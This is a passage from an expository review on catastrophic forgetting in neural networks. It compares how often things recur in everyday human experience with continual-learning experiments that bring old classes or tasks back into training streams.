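According to *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, just three people account for about 80% of the faces that infants see in their first year. Newer recordings suggest that the objects children see are also unevenly distributed outside mealtimes. Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, ran an object detector over more than 3 million frames from BabyView, a collection of videos that 31 young children recorded at home with head-mounted cameras. A few categories, such as cups and chairs, dominated, while most were rare.

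Skew of this kind supports the third premise for common things and weakens it for the rest. Suppose a learner has 1,000 things to remember and encounters each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words. The most common thing returns after seven or eight encounters on average, the hundredth after about 750, and the last after about 7,500. In an even rotation, every one would return after 1,000. The 133 most common things return sooner than that and make up 73% of all encounters, so a random sample of moments from the learner's life would mostly contain things that return often. The other 867 things return later than they would in an even rotation.

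### Why the same things return

Some of this order comes from the body, since people get hungry, tired and dirty every day and use particular tools and routines to deal with each. Ramirez and colleagues report that infants encounter food or dishes, including toy ones, about five times a day. Social calendars add the weekly cycle seen in the diaries. Most people also live in one home, work in one or two places and deal with a limited set of colleagues and relatives, so new occasions mostly involve familiar people and places.

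Different activities also share objects and skills. An infant may come across the same cup at the table, on the floor, in the car and in the sink. An adult who takes up bookkeeping keeps practising subtraction, and one who starts a cookery course keeps reading. As with the shuffled tasks, a later activity can protect what was learned in an earlier one without repeating that activity.

Anderson and Schooler's explanation of the curve, which builds on a model of library loans, has two parts. The first is that items differ in how often they are needed. For example, a woman might have ten correspondents who each write on half of all days, at random, and ten who each write on one day in a hundred. Someone who wrote yesterday is probably a frequent writer, and the chance of another message from them today is about 49%. Someone who has been silent for two weeks is almost certainly a rare writer,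 and the chance is close to 1%. So the need probability drops steeply with time since the last message, even though nobody's habits have changed.

The second part is that habits change. Items rise and fall in importance, as a news story does, and some are more volatile than others. Pachur and colleagues found evidence for this when they held frequency equal by looking only at people with exactly two contacts in the past 30 days. If the two contacts fell on consecutive days, a third was more likely soon afterwards, but less likely after a long gap, than if the two had been spread out. Anderson and Schooler had found the same crossover in all three of their records. The spacing suggests whether a matter is passing (two mentions close together) or lasting (two far apart).

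Whether everyday experience is well mixed depends partly on how stable people's habits are. If habits were fixed, experience would be well mixed over a long enough period, and rare things would be rare throughout. When habits change, material can be common for a month and then largely disappear.

### Blocked within the hour, interleaved over days

Over a single morning, a toddler's experience resembles blocked training. In *Episodes of experience and generative intelligence*, Smith and Karmazyn-Raz describe toddlers' experience as a series of extended episodes, each with a main theme and many interruptions. In their example, a parent tries to put shoes and socks on a child while the dog goes for a shoe and the child finds old cereal on the floor. Shoes, socks and feet keep coming back for several minutes until the episode ends. The next episode about shoes may come hours later or the next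 day.

In the mealtime recordings, a meal lasted 11 minutes on average. If a learner took one training step every five seconds, the interval at which Ramirez and colleagues sampled images, a meal would be a run of about 130 steps. As with the school timetable, the same stream is blocked at a shorter timescale (here, minutes) and interleaved at a longer one (days).

Dividing experience into two time scales is a simplification. *Integrating cognition in the laboratory with cognition in the real world* points out that some everyday tasks have components on very different time scales. In language, for example, children exchange information with adults within milliseconds and minutes, but the statistics of those exchanges build up over months. A speech sound may return within a second, while a particular story may return only after a week. School terms, jobs and friendships come and go over months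 or years.

Jones, Scott and Mozer (2024), in *Human-like Learning in Temporally Structured Environments*, summarise this by saying that natural environments have correlations at a wide range of time scales, which they model with 1/f noise. The correlation here is how well the value of some quantity today, such as how much Spanish a person uses, predicts its value later. If only one process drives the quantity, the correlation fades exponentially and is soon gone. Jones and colleagues instead treat the state of the environment as a sum of processes with different time scales. The table compares a single process that fades over 10 days with an equal mixture of four that fade over 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days.

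| Days apart | Correlation, one process | Correlation, four processes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | below 0.001 | 0.09 |

The mixture loses about a quarter of the correlation with each tenfold increase in the gap, because the longer gap outlasts one more process. This pattern is called 1/f noise because, when the fluctuation is broken down into cycles of different frequencies $f$, the variance at each frequency is proportional to $1/f$. Cycles lasting between one and two hours therefore contribute as much variance as those lasting between one and two years.

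The time scales on which experience changes affect whether it is ever well mixed. If there were only one time scale, of ten days, a year of experience would be a fair sample of the whole. With 1/f structure, a longer stretch averages out the faster changes but brings in slower ones, so a year is a poor sample of a decade. Infants' experience changes slowly in this way. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, found that faces were in view for 15 minutes of each waking hour in their youngest infants and only 5 minutes in the oldest. Everyday life therefore combines random order, the good case in the theory, with slow drift, the bad one.

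It is uncertain how closely a person's sequence of tasks follows a 1/f pattern. Jones (2026), in *Inductive bias for temporal structure in humans and AI*, calls 1/f noise a ubiquitous signature of natural complex systems, but that generalises across many kinds of system. The case for it as a model of human experience rests partly on how well it accounts for human learning and forgetting. A neural network learning rule based on the same assumption also does well on changing streams.

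### What seldom or never returns

Some experiences happen only once, such as witnessing a particular accident or attending a particular wedding. Later weddings repeat only what weddings have in common, so the details of the earlier one return only through conversation and photographs.

Students often stop encountering a school subject on a known date. A student who takes chemistry for two years and then studies law encounters chemistry often, then almost never. The crossover between clustered and spread-out encounters suggests that such a history is a poor sign of future need. A more extreme case is an emigrant who uses a first language every day for 20 years and then hardly encounters it again. Under the frequency rule alone, those 20 years would be strong evidence of continued need.

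Emigration also takes away a whole set of people, streets, foods and words at once, whereas the recency curves average over items as if each came and went separately. One activity might have kept another in practice through the parts they share, but the move can remove those shared parts too.

### Items, tasks and skills

All these records count items, such as words, people and objects, whereas the argument about catastrophic interference concerns tasks. Gandhi and colleagues extend the finding from items to tasks when they cite Anderson and Schooler for the claim that the probability of encountering a task declines as a power law. They build this assumption into their simulations, which draw old tasks on such a schedule. They also list power laws in other data, including retweets, electrical blackouts and word counts in a novel, but these describe how common or how large things are, which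 does not determine how far apart the occurrences of any one item fall.

Records of how often items recur could understate or overstate how much practice people get. Someone who has not done long division for ten years may have subtracted and multiplied every week, and so practised parts of the skill. But encountering something is not the same as practising it. A reader who sees "Reagan" in a headline has to recognise the name, which is easier than producing it, and hearing a neighbour play the piano does little for one's own playing.

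No one seems to have measured how long a representative group of people go between occasions to use whole skills, such as a second language, a statistical method or a musical instrument. However, the obstacle that stopped Anderson and Schooler from following people around is now smaller. In *Characterizing young children's everyday activities using video question-answering models*, Sepuri, Aw and colleagues used AI models to label ten-second clips from 868 hours of BabyView video by location and by activity, such as eating or dancing. Activities are much closer to tasks than objects such as cups are. Sepuri and colleagues note that the rhythms of these activities had been impractical to study, partly because people had to annotate video by hand.

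Coverage is now the tighter limit, because those 868 hours average 28 hours per child, while the BabyView project's *Dataset* page equates a year of one child's experience with 4,000 hours. The second release has 1,428 hours, more than a third of that total, but they are spread over many children. Gaps of months between two uses of the same skill will show up only in records of the same person over years.

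## Neural networks trained on streams in which old material returns

Whether everyday recurrence is enough to prevent catastrophic interference depends on the learner, so it cannot be determined from records of headlines, contacts and mealtimes alone. The guarantees for linear models do not show how networks with many layers perform on harder tasks with limited training. Several groups have studied this by training ordinary image classifiers on streams in which old material returns at a chosen rate.

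### Why the standard tests leave recurrence out

Most research on forgetting in networks uses streams in which old material never returns, partly because such streams are easy to make. A researcher takes an existing collection of pictures, divides its classes (categories such as cats or ships) into groups, and trains the network on one group after another. Dividing MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, this way gives five stages with two digits each. After the fifth stage, the network has to recognise all ten digits, although it last trained on the first two in the first stage.

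Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021), in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?*, argue that benchmarks in which old classes never return inflate forgetting. A robot that handles objects, or a program that follows financial markets, keeps meeting the same kinds of input, so some of the forgetting on these benchmarks comes from the schedule and would not occur in use. The design also favours replay, because replay brings back old classes when the environment does not. It also prevents the learner from using how often a class returns to estimate how likely it is to be needed again.

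The advantage of the standard design, in which nothing returns, is that a correct answer about an old class must come from what the network has kept. In a stream with recurrence, it may come from recent practice. Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, grant that excluding recurrence makes the measurement clearer, though it also makes it impossible to see whether knowledge builds up over repeated visits. The argument about human memory requires measuring that build-up.

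### Old tasks in shrinking amounts

In 2022, Lyndgaard, Tidler and colleagues made an early attempt to copy the everyday schedule that Anderson and Schooler had measured. They trained a network on four logical functions in turn (AND, OR, XOR and NAND), each of which turns two yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. Earlier functions kept returning, but their share of the examples fell as a power function of the number of functions introduced since. Gandhi and colleagues, whose group includes one of the same researchers, report that this schedule seemed to reduce interference. However, the 2022 study did not compare the schedule with joint training or other remedies, and the tasks were tiny, with only four possible inputs each.

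Gandhi and colleagues moved on to permuted MNIST. Every task in it uses the same 60,000 training pictures of digits, but each task scrambles the pixels in its own fixed way, so that ten tasks amount to ten different alphabets for the same ten digits. Training ran in ten stages. Each stage brought 60,000 examples of a new task, mixed with examples of all the earlier ones in numbers given by

$$60{,}000\,x^{-2}$$

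where $x$ is 1 for the new task, 2 for the task before it, and so on. In the last stage, the ninth task therefore supplied 15,000 examples, the eighth 6,666 and the first only 600.

For comparison, they trained one network without returning to old material and another with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks. In their version of joint training, every stage repeated all earlier tasks in full.

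| Training | Old examples over ten stages | Accuracy after ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No return | 0 | 0.472 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0 | 0.743 |
| Power-law return | about 247,000 | 0.901 |
| Joint training | 2,700,000 | 0.936 |

Power-law return closed 92% of the gap between no return and joint training, with 9% as many old examples as joint training. The remaining gap was 0.035 (the paper has 0.35, a misprint). With twice as many tasks, 20, the gap was 0.023, so it did not widen. This may be because Gandhi and colleagues first chose the oldest task's final share, here 1% of its original 60,000 examples, and fitted the curve to that point. Keeping the same 1% over 20 stages would require a flatter curve, with an exponent of about 1.5, and so more old examples in every stage.

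Accuracy collapsed when the oldest task's final share was below 1%. Lowering that share also makes the whole curve steeper, so the collapse doesn't show that only the oldest task had become too rare. Going from 1% to 0.1% raises the exponent from 2 to 3 and cuts the total number of old examples in the last stage from about 33,000 to about 12,000.

Another test held the total amount of old material constant and varied only how it was divided among the tasks. The table shows the results for the last stage under the smallest budget, one old example for every ten new ones.

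| Schedule | Task 1 (oldest) | Task 5 | Task 9 (most recent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 666 | 666 | 666 |
| Power law | 143 | 552 | 1,510 |
| Exponential | 1 | 69 | 3,792 |

Uniform return gave the best accuracy, followed by the power law and then the exponential. This order makes sense because the test weighted every task equally, while the exponential schedule gave 63% of its budget to a single recent task. Schedules that favour recent tasks would do better on a test that weighted tasks by how likely the learner was to need them, so the result doesn't show that the everyday pattern is a bad one to learn from. It does count against the idea that a power law is especially good at protecting memory. The power law's advantage over the exponential seems to come from giving old tasks more of the budget.

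A later version of the study, *Natural Mitigation of Catastrophic Interference* (2024), uses photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 small training pictures each. The network was trained on ten new classes in each of ten stages. It then had to choose among all 100 classes without being told which stage a picture came from. Accuracy was 0.505 with joint training, 0.429 with power-law return and 0.076 with no return. Elastic weight consolidation had scored respectably on the scrambled digits but reached only 0.079 on this test, which required the network to tell apart classes from different stages.

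Photographs also required more recurrence than scrambled digits. Under power-law return, accuracy was 0.43 when the last stage included 10% of the pictures from the oldest classes, or 50 per class. It fell to 0.29 with 1%, or five per class, although that share had been enough for scrambled digits.

### How much returns and how long it stays away

These experiments vary how much old material comes back, but they barely test long absences. Even in the last stage of the permuted MNIST schedule, one example in every 155 came from the oldest task, whereas a person who goes three months without speaking Polish gets no practice in that time. Recurrence intervals stayed short throughout, and the result could have been very different if the same 600 examples had been gathered into one block at the start of the stage.

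The power law also differs from Anderson and Schooler's, which depends on the time since an item last appeared. In the simulations, $x$ counts the stages since a task was first introduced, and every task appears in every later stage.

The exponent of 2 also doesn't come from everyday records, and it is much steeper than the 0.73 to 0.91 found in them. With the email exponent of 0.83, the oldest task would have kept about 8,900 examples in the last stage instead of 600. The simulated schedule was therefore harsher than everyday life because old material dwindled faster, although it was gentler in never letting that material disappear.

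The rival method, elastic weight consolidation, saw no old examples, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of 247,000 old examples. The later version adds fairer comparisons. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary replay buffer that supplied the same total number of old examples reached 0.399, a little below the power law's 0.429. But the two procedures are similar. The returning pictures in each stage were a random selection from those that had returned in the stage before, so the network saw fewer and fewer of the same pictures. In effect, this is a replay buffer that keeps fewer examples as they get older. It differs from everyday experience, in which objects seldom look the same twice.

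### Hundreds of stages from a fixed set of classes

Lesort and colleagues train networks on streams in which classes disappear and later return. For each stage, they draw a few classes at random, train the network on those alone, and then test it on every class. CIFAR-10, for example, has ten classes, and each stage might use two of them, such as frogs and ships.

The chance that a given class misses a stage is 9/10 for the first draw times 8/9 for the second, or 4/5, so the class appears in one stage in five. If each stage uses $C$ of $N$ classes, a class returns every $N/C$ stages on average. The same pair returns only once in 45 stages, because ten classes form 45 pairs. The actual gaps vary a good deal. A class has about a 1% chance of being absent from the next 20 stages, and over 1,000 stages each class will have about two absences that long.

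In the first few stages, the network learned the current classes and lost the others, like the addition network of 1989. But over hundreds of stages, its accuracy on the whole set rose, and on MNIST most versions of training eventually matched joint training. Learning a new pair still lowered accuracy on the other classes, but by less as the stream went on, as in the two-weight example. Lesort and colleagues found the same rise on six image collections and with several network designs.

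Returning to old material every five stages does not guarantee that a network will retain it, however. In another experiment, five CIFAR-100 classes returned at that rate, but the stages in between used other classes with scrambled pixels. The network forgot the five classes completely between visits. Its relearning savings grew with each return, but its test scores did not reflect this. Image networks rely on the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which scrambling destroys, so the intervening stages gave the network no practice at the features the old task required. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 stream, training on ships may maintain some of what the network needs to recognise lorries.

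The regularity of the gaps mattered surprisingly little. When Lesort and colleagues made recently used classes less likely to come up again, which evens out the gaps without changing their average, accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not change. A fixed sequence of pairs also did no worse than a random one. Random order had an advantage in linear regression when there were far more tasks than weights, which left much less spare capacity than a large network has when learning ten classes.

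Accuracy did fall when the streams used only some of the 45 pairs of classes. If two classes, say frogs and toads, never appear in the same stage, the network never trains on telling them apart, however often each returns. This may be less of a problem in everyday experience, since a kitchen or a street contains many kinds of object at once.

### Momentum and output masking

Two details of the training method strongly affected how much the network gained from recurrence. One was momentum, a common addition to gradient descent in which each step also continues in the direction of earlier steps. With a typical setting, nine tenths of the previous step carries over into the next, so the first few dozen steps of a new stage still contain a remnant of the old one. Lesort and colleagues suggest that this mixture causes interference. Another, simpler reason may be that momentum of this strength,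 at the same learning rate, moves the network about ten times as far while the gradient keeps pointing the same way, as it tends to during a long run on one task.

The other detail was how training treated classes absent from the current stage. A classifier has one output for each class, and training raises the output for the correct class and lowers the rest. During a stage of frogs and ships, every example lowers the output for cats, because "cat" is always wrong. After enough steps the network will never answer "cat", even if its earlier layers can still distinguish cats. Output masking excludes the absent classes from the calculation, so their outputs stay as they were. It needs only the labels of the current batch, with no stored pictures.

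Gradient descent with masking and without momentum was the most dependable combination, with accuracy building up at every learning rate that Lesort and colleagues tried. Training with momentum could also work without masking, but depended more on the settings. Much of what looks like lost knowledge in these streams is therefore a bias in the last layer, which a small change to the loss can prevent.

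Longer runs also had mixed effects. On CIFAR-10, several passes through each stage's pictures gave better results than the fewest possible steps, but further passes eventually caused more forgetting than learning. Because the number of stages was fixed, longer runs also meant more training in total, so this is weak evidence that long runs are good in themselves.

### Common and rare classes in one stream

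Everyday experience mixes common things with rare ones. Lesort and colleagues imitated this by giving each class of CIFAR-100 its own chance of appearing. They trained networks of several widths (numbers of units per layer) for 1,000 stages of ten classes each and measured accuracy over the last 100 stages.

| Chance of appearing in a stage | Expected appearances in 1,000 stages | Accuracy, narrowest network | Accuracy, widest network |
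|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | at least 100 | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 15.4% | 32.0% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 to 10 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| below 0.001 | less than 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The bottom row is weak evidence about forgetting, because many of those classes will never have appeared. The rest of the table has a milder version of this problem, because classes that return rarely also get less practice. The figures therefore cannot separate the harm done by long gaps from the harm done by too little practice. Widening the network helped most with moderately frequent classes, doubling accuracy on them. That fits the view that size accounts for some of the resistance to interference, but extra width did almost nothing for classes that appeared only a few times.

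Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, built a stream generator that removes this confusion. It uses every picture in a collection exactly once and lets the user set the number of classes per stage. With MNIST and five stages, two classes per stage gives the standard test, in which no class returns. Ten classes per stage puts all the digits in every stage, each time with new pictures. With settings in between, each class returns in some of the stages. Raising the number spreads the same pictures of each class over more stages, so the amount of practice stays the same and only its distribution changes.

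Hemati and colleagues ran these streams on CIFAR-100 and a harder collection, Tiny ImageNet, with and without replay. Replay's advantage over plain training, usually called fine-tuning, shrank as classes returned in more of the stages, but fine-tuning caught up only when the streams contained a great deal of repetition. A method that trains the network to preserve its earlier outputs gained more from moderate repetition, and on Tiny ImageNet it overtook replay without storing any images.

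Every picture in this experiment was new, so it also shows that the return of a class can help even when no example repeats. Stojanov, Mishra and colleagues had found something similar in 2019, in *Incremental Object Learning from Contiguous Views*. They modelled their streams on how infants handle toys, so each object turned through a continuous series of views and returned later from other angles. According to Cossu and colleagues, even a little repetition helped, and accuracy approached that of joint training as repetition increased. A 2021 follow-up got the same result with networks that learned to reconstruct objects instead of naming them.

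### Classes absent from the current stage

A second generator by Hemati and colleagues produces streams of any length. After a class first appears, it has a set chance of returning in each later stage, and old pictures may be repeated. In one stream of 500 stages, that chance was 20% for every class. Fine-tuning was about 25 percentage points less accurate than replay after 100 stages, but 7 points less accurate after 500, because replay had levelled off while fine-tuning kept improving.

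Accuracy on a single class shows how the network improved. Early in the stream, accuracy dropped to zero as soon as a stage left the class out. Later it dropped less and stayed higher until the class returned. The early layers, which respond to features that many classes share, changed a lot at first and then settled, while the later layers kept changing to the end. Recurrence seems to have produced a stable set of general features first, while the finer distinctions between classes kept shifting from stage to stage.

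In streams that mixed common and rare classes, results were much worse for the rare ones. Common classes appeared in every stage, while each rare class had a 10% chance of appearing in any given stage, so only rare classes were ever absent. The replay method in the table stored 2,000 CIFAR-100 images, divided equally among the classes.

| Share of classes that were rare | Fine-tuning, all classes | Fine-tuning, absent classes | Replay, all classes | Replay, absent classes |
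|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.0% | 5.0% | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| 30% | 49.0% | 7.3% | 55.3% | 34.5% |
| 50% | 40.8% | 8.0% | 52.0% | 35.7% |

When few classes were rare, replay did little for overall average accuracy but preserved more of the absent classes. Fine-tuning lost nearly all of them, while replay kept about a third, and buffers that give more space to rare classes kept more. On Tiny ImageNet with 10% rare classes, accuracy on absent classes was 10.4% with replay and 2.0% with fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning had the higher overall average (33.5% against 32.2%). A test mainly on recently seen classes would miss this loss.

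### Short streams and specialised methods

Long streams were important to the success of fine-tuning. The organisers of a 2023 research competition built CIFAR-100 streams of only 50 stages and barred entrants from storing pictures. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) reports the results alongside those for a 20-stage stream in which no class returned.

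| Method | Streams with recurrence | Stream without recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 7.83% | 1.67% |
| Replay of 2,000 pictures | 21.91% | 25.35% |
| Winning entry | 62.75% | 24.30% |

Joint training reached 65.12%. Fine-tuning gained from recurrence but reached only 7.83%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. The winning entry nearly matched joint training. It trained separate copies of the network on each stage and never changed them afterwards, then combined the predictions for each class from the latest copies trained on that class. Because the copies shared no weights, new training could not overwrite earlier learning, and each time a class returned, the entry could learn to distinguish it from different classes. The best result thus combined recurrence with separate storage, which are competing explanations of human memory.

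In *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2025) found that fine-tuning with output masking was more accurate in a stream where classes returned. Their networks began with 50 classes of CIFAR-100. In one stream, ten further stages each added five new classes and no class returned, and accuracy averaged 14.2%. In the other, 99 short stages followed, each with a 15% chance of including any given class, and accuracy averaged 36.2%. The streams also differed in the number and length of their stages, so recurrence may not account for the whole gain. Without masking, accuracy collapsed, and the networks forgot classes roughly in proportion to how long ago they had last seen them.

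Giving the classes unequal chances of returning made little difference in this study, lowering the average for fine-tuning from 36.2% to 34.2%. But the chances were only mildly unequal. Most were between about 5% and 30%, a far narrower range than in everyday life or in the streams where rare classes disappeared.

Several methods designed for streams without recurrence did worse when classes came back. PASS, for example, averaged 62.1% in the first stream and 30.2% in the second, below plain fine-tuning. Such methods store a summary of each old class to use in place of the missing pictures. Tscheschner and colleagues suspect that the summaries became misleading when a short stage showed only part of a class. Elastic weight consolidation improved slightly, from 45.9% to 47.7%. The ranking of methods on the standard benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how they would do when old material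 returns, as Cossu and colleagues had warned.

### How much recurrence was enough

How often old material had to return to be retained varied between experiments. Networks retained scrambled digits when the oldest task supplied one example in 155, but photographs had to make up a much larger share. Lesort and colleagues gave all classes an equal chance of appearing and used output masking. They found that CIFAR-100 classes returning at least every ten stages reached more than half the accuracy of joint training by the end of 1,000 stages. In the unbalanced streams of Hemati and colleagues, rare classes also returned every ten stages on average, but fine-tuned networks forgot almost all of them when they were absent. The most likely reasons are competition from classes that were always present and the lack of masking. Masking would have kept training on those classes from lowering the outputs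 for the rare ones.

If one stage stands for one meal or one day, the networks can be roughly compared with the everyday records. The objects that infants saw at 45% of meals would belong with the frequent classes that the networks learned well. The objects' names, which adults spoke at 7% of meals, would fall in the band where accuracy was 15% in a narrow network and 32% in a wide one. The median acquaintance in the Berlin diaries, with a 5.5% chance of contact per day, would fall in the same band. The comparison probably understates how much recurrence helps people, because each stage in the experiment with mixed frequencies was a full pass through about 5,000 pictures of ten classes, and a learner that changed less in a day would forget less between encounters.

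The networks consistently forgot the things that seldom returned. In Lesort and colleagues' stream, where classes recurred at different frequencies, longer training improved accuracy only for the most frequent classes. In a world where a few things are common and most are rare, natural recurrence can therefore keep a plain network competent at most of what it meets in a day, while it forgets most of the different things it has learned. Recurrence at these rates does not explain how people remember many words and faces that they seldom meet.

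## Forgetting and relearning when tasks alternate

When a network's accuracy on an absent class falls to zero, we can't tell from that score how quickly the network would relearn the class when it returns, or whether it would forget as much during the next absence. Both depend on how the weights change during the gap. Two alternating tasks are the simplest case for studying this.

### Two tasks in turn

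Mayo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on their two five-category halves of CIFAR-10. Each task had its own set of outputs, so training on one task could damage performance on the other only by changing the layers they shared. They ran each simulation 30 times, with new starting weights and new divisions of the categories, and every schedule gave each task 90 passes. They recorded accuracy on each batch just before training on it, which measures how well the network performs a task when the task comes up.

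Accuracy on a task dropped whenever training switched to the other task, and it dropped further after a longer run on the other task. When training returned to the first task, accuracy recovered far faster than it had first risen. With runs of three passes, this quick recovery did not appear in the early returns but grew stronger with practice. Replacing one of the tasks with photographs of house numbers made both the drops and the recoveries larger. The two halves of CIFAR-10 probably need many of the same features, so training on one half keeps some of the other's features in use.

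The drop never disappeared completely. Even late in training, the network needed several updates, each using 512 pictures, to get back to its best after a switch. People also respond more slowly just after switching between two practised tasks, but they can recover by the second trial.

When Mayo and colleagues informally asked other researchers whether a network could ever master both tasks this way, they were split about evenly. In a longer experiment with runs of 15 passes, the network learned both tasks, and its accuracy on new pictures also kept improving. This took more than twice the training that either task needs alone. With one long block of each task, the network forgot the first task, as usual.

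### Three groups of weights

As in the two-weight examples, each run does less harm to the other task as the errors shrink. Mayo and colleagues also suggest how the two tasks come to share the network. They sort the weights into three groups:

- weights that both tasks push in the same direction
- weights that only one task pushes
- weights that the two tasks push in opposite directions

In Mayo and colleagues' account, weights in the first two groups grow, while those in the third end up contributing to neither task. Alternation would then separate the two tasks without any special mechanism. But they did not test this by measuring individual weights.

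The two-weight examples give the account mixed support. In the first example, where the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 0), task A pushes the first weight up and task B pushes it down, and it ends at zero. Only A pushes the second weight, which grows to 2, as the account predicts. In the example with inputs 60 degrees apart, however, B pushes the first weight up and A pushes it back down in every cycle after the first fit, yet that weight settles at 1 and supplies A's entire output. The opposing pushes fade as both errors shrink, so two tasks can push a weight in opposite directions throughout training and both still use it at the end.

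How a network represents its first task may also affect how much it forgets. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares networks that capture a regularity once, in shared features, with networks that spread it across several tangled pieces. It repeatedly fine-tunes each network on a new pattern in one part of its input range, then back on the old pattern. The networks with shared features forgot less in the part of the range left out of fine-tuning.

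### Savings that the test score does not reveal

Some relearning savings reflect accuracy that the network never lost. In the 60-degree example, the error on A is 1 at the start of training and 0.433 when A first returns. If each gradient step removes a fixed share of the error, the current error alone determines how long relearning takes. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 28% fewer steps on the first return than it did in the initial training, and 74% fewer on the second.

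It is harder to establish that a network keeps traces of learning that don't appear in its answers. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, looked for such traces in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Zhou used 576 invented facts, each with eight possible answers. For each fact, one copy of the model learned the correct answer, a second saw the same names and answers without the link between them, and a third learned a wrong answer. All three then trained on the same series of other facts.

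When Zhou retrained the copies on the correct answer, the first improved faster than the second. The third had no advantage over the second, so practice at answering the question could not alone explain the first copy's faster improvement. Relearning a fact took about 18% fewer updates than learning it from scratch. However, forgetting was only partial, and the first copy still favoured the correct answer slightly more than the second when retraining began. Its advantage remained after a statistical correction for this head start, but Zhou studied only one model.

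*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) offers a reason such traces might survive. It describes two processes: a quick loss of access to all the old facts together, and a slower erosion of each fact separately. Briefly returning to old material could then restore access to many facts before the network relearns them one by one.

Savings also depend on the length of the gap. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned an artificial grammar and then trained on a version with half the rules deleted. The longer this second stage lasted, the longer the network took to relearn the deleted rules. After a moderate gap, it still relearned most of them faster than a network starting from random weights could learn them. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a similar advantage in speech models trained on one language, then another, then the first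 again.

### Ten tasks with continued practice

Experiments with only two tasks may be misleading. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2020), Davidson and Mozer trained a network to answer yes-or-no questions about pictures of coloured, textured shapes, such as whether a picture contained a red object. A context signal indicated which question to answer. Each of the ten training stages added a question. Half of the examples in a stage came from the new task, and the other half were split equally among the older tasks. A stage ended when the network reached 95% accuracy on every task so far. Davidson and Mozer repeated the whole sequence 180 times.

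The second task badly disrupted the first, and having learned the first slowed the learning of the second. But from the third task on, each new task took less training than the one before, and old tasks needed less and less retraining. By the last few stages, a new task hardly disturbed the first one. The early problems nearly disappeared when the first two tasks concerned different properties, such as colour and shape, or when the context signal also reached the network's first layer. Experiments that stop after two tasks, as McCloskey and Cohen's did, may therefore measure interference at its worst.

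Each stage mixed old and new examples, so these results don't show how fast the network would forget without practice. Davidson and Mozer measured this separately by copying the network at the start of each stage and training the copy on the new task alone. The more often the network had practised an old task in earlier stages, the more slowly the copy forgot it.

They compare this to the benefit of spaced practice in people. But a task that had come back nine times had also received more training in total, and they did not compare it with a task that had received the same amount of training in a single block. The experiment therefore shows that continued practice makes a task harder to forget, but not how much of the effect comes from spreading the practice out.

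### Recovery before the material returns

Relearning savings appear once a task comes back, but Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found in *Reawakening knowledge* that a network can start to recover before then. They fine-tuned Pythia language models, with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, on news articles in a fixed cycle.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on 100 articles, taking ten gradient steps on each and going through the series five times in the same order. The model's loss on the first article fell during training on it, then rose during training on the others. In the second round, however, this loss peaked at about the 60th article and then started to fall. By the time the first article came round again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten in that round. It never saw two articles together, so it could not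 have learned their order from the text. When the researchers shuffled the order in every round, the recovery disappeared.

The effect was stronger in larger models, with a sharp rise between 160 million and 410 million weights. It also appeared, more weakly, in models that started from random weights, so it doesn't require earlier training. It was stronger with more gradient steps and shorter texts, which let the model fit each article better.

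Yang and colleagues measured the loss on each article just before training on it to see whether a fixed order helps in practice. The table shows the average losses for rounds two to five.

| Model size (weights) | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

The fixed order lowered this loss by 19% to 32%. The measure suits a fixed order because it tests each article when recovery is furthest along.

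Yang and colleagues propose that articles trained one after another come to resemble each other inside the network. A gradient step on one then also lowers the loss on its neighbours, which happens when the two gradients have a positive inner product. They illustrate this with a toy model in which each task has a slowly changing position. The loss on a task is half the squared distance between its position and a fast-moving point. Each time training switches to another task, a gradient step first moves that task's position a little towards the point, which is still at the previous task's position. The point then jumps to the current task's position.

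Each task therefore moves towards the one before it, and over several rounds the tasks' positions form a ring in the order of training. As the point travels round the ring, it moves away from any given task for about half the cycle and then back towards it, so the loss on that task rises and then falls.

The weights of the real models followed a similar path, a gradually tightening spiral with one turn per round. Training on an article also lowered the loss on the previous article, nearly as much as on the next one. This result fits an explanation based on growing similarity better than one based on a learned prediction of what comes next. The toy model does not explain why language models show the effect more strongly than image networks.

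The effect disappears when the order is shuffled, so it could help people only where their days follow a regular sequence, such as a morning routine. The weekly peaks in the Berlin diaries suggest some such regularity, but much of what recurs in everyday life is less predictable.

### Weights with fast and slow parts

Mayo and colleagues, and Davidson and Mozer, both found that forgetting in their networks was close to exponential. The probability that old knowledge will be needed declines as a power function instead, so an ordinary network may lose that knowledge sooner than this probability would justify.

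Jones, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in Temporally Structured Environments*, designed a learner for environments that change on many time scales at once. They replace each weight $w$ with a sum of subweights $\omega_i$, which follow the rule

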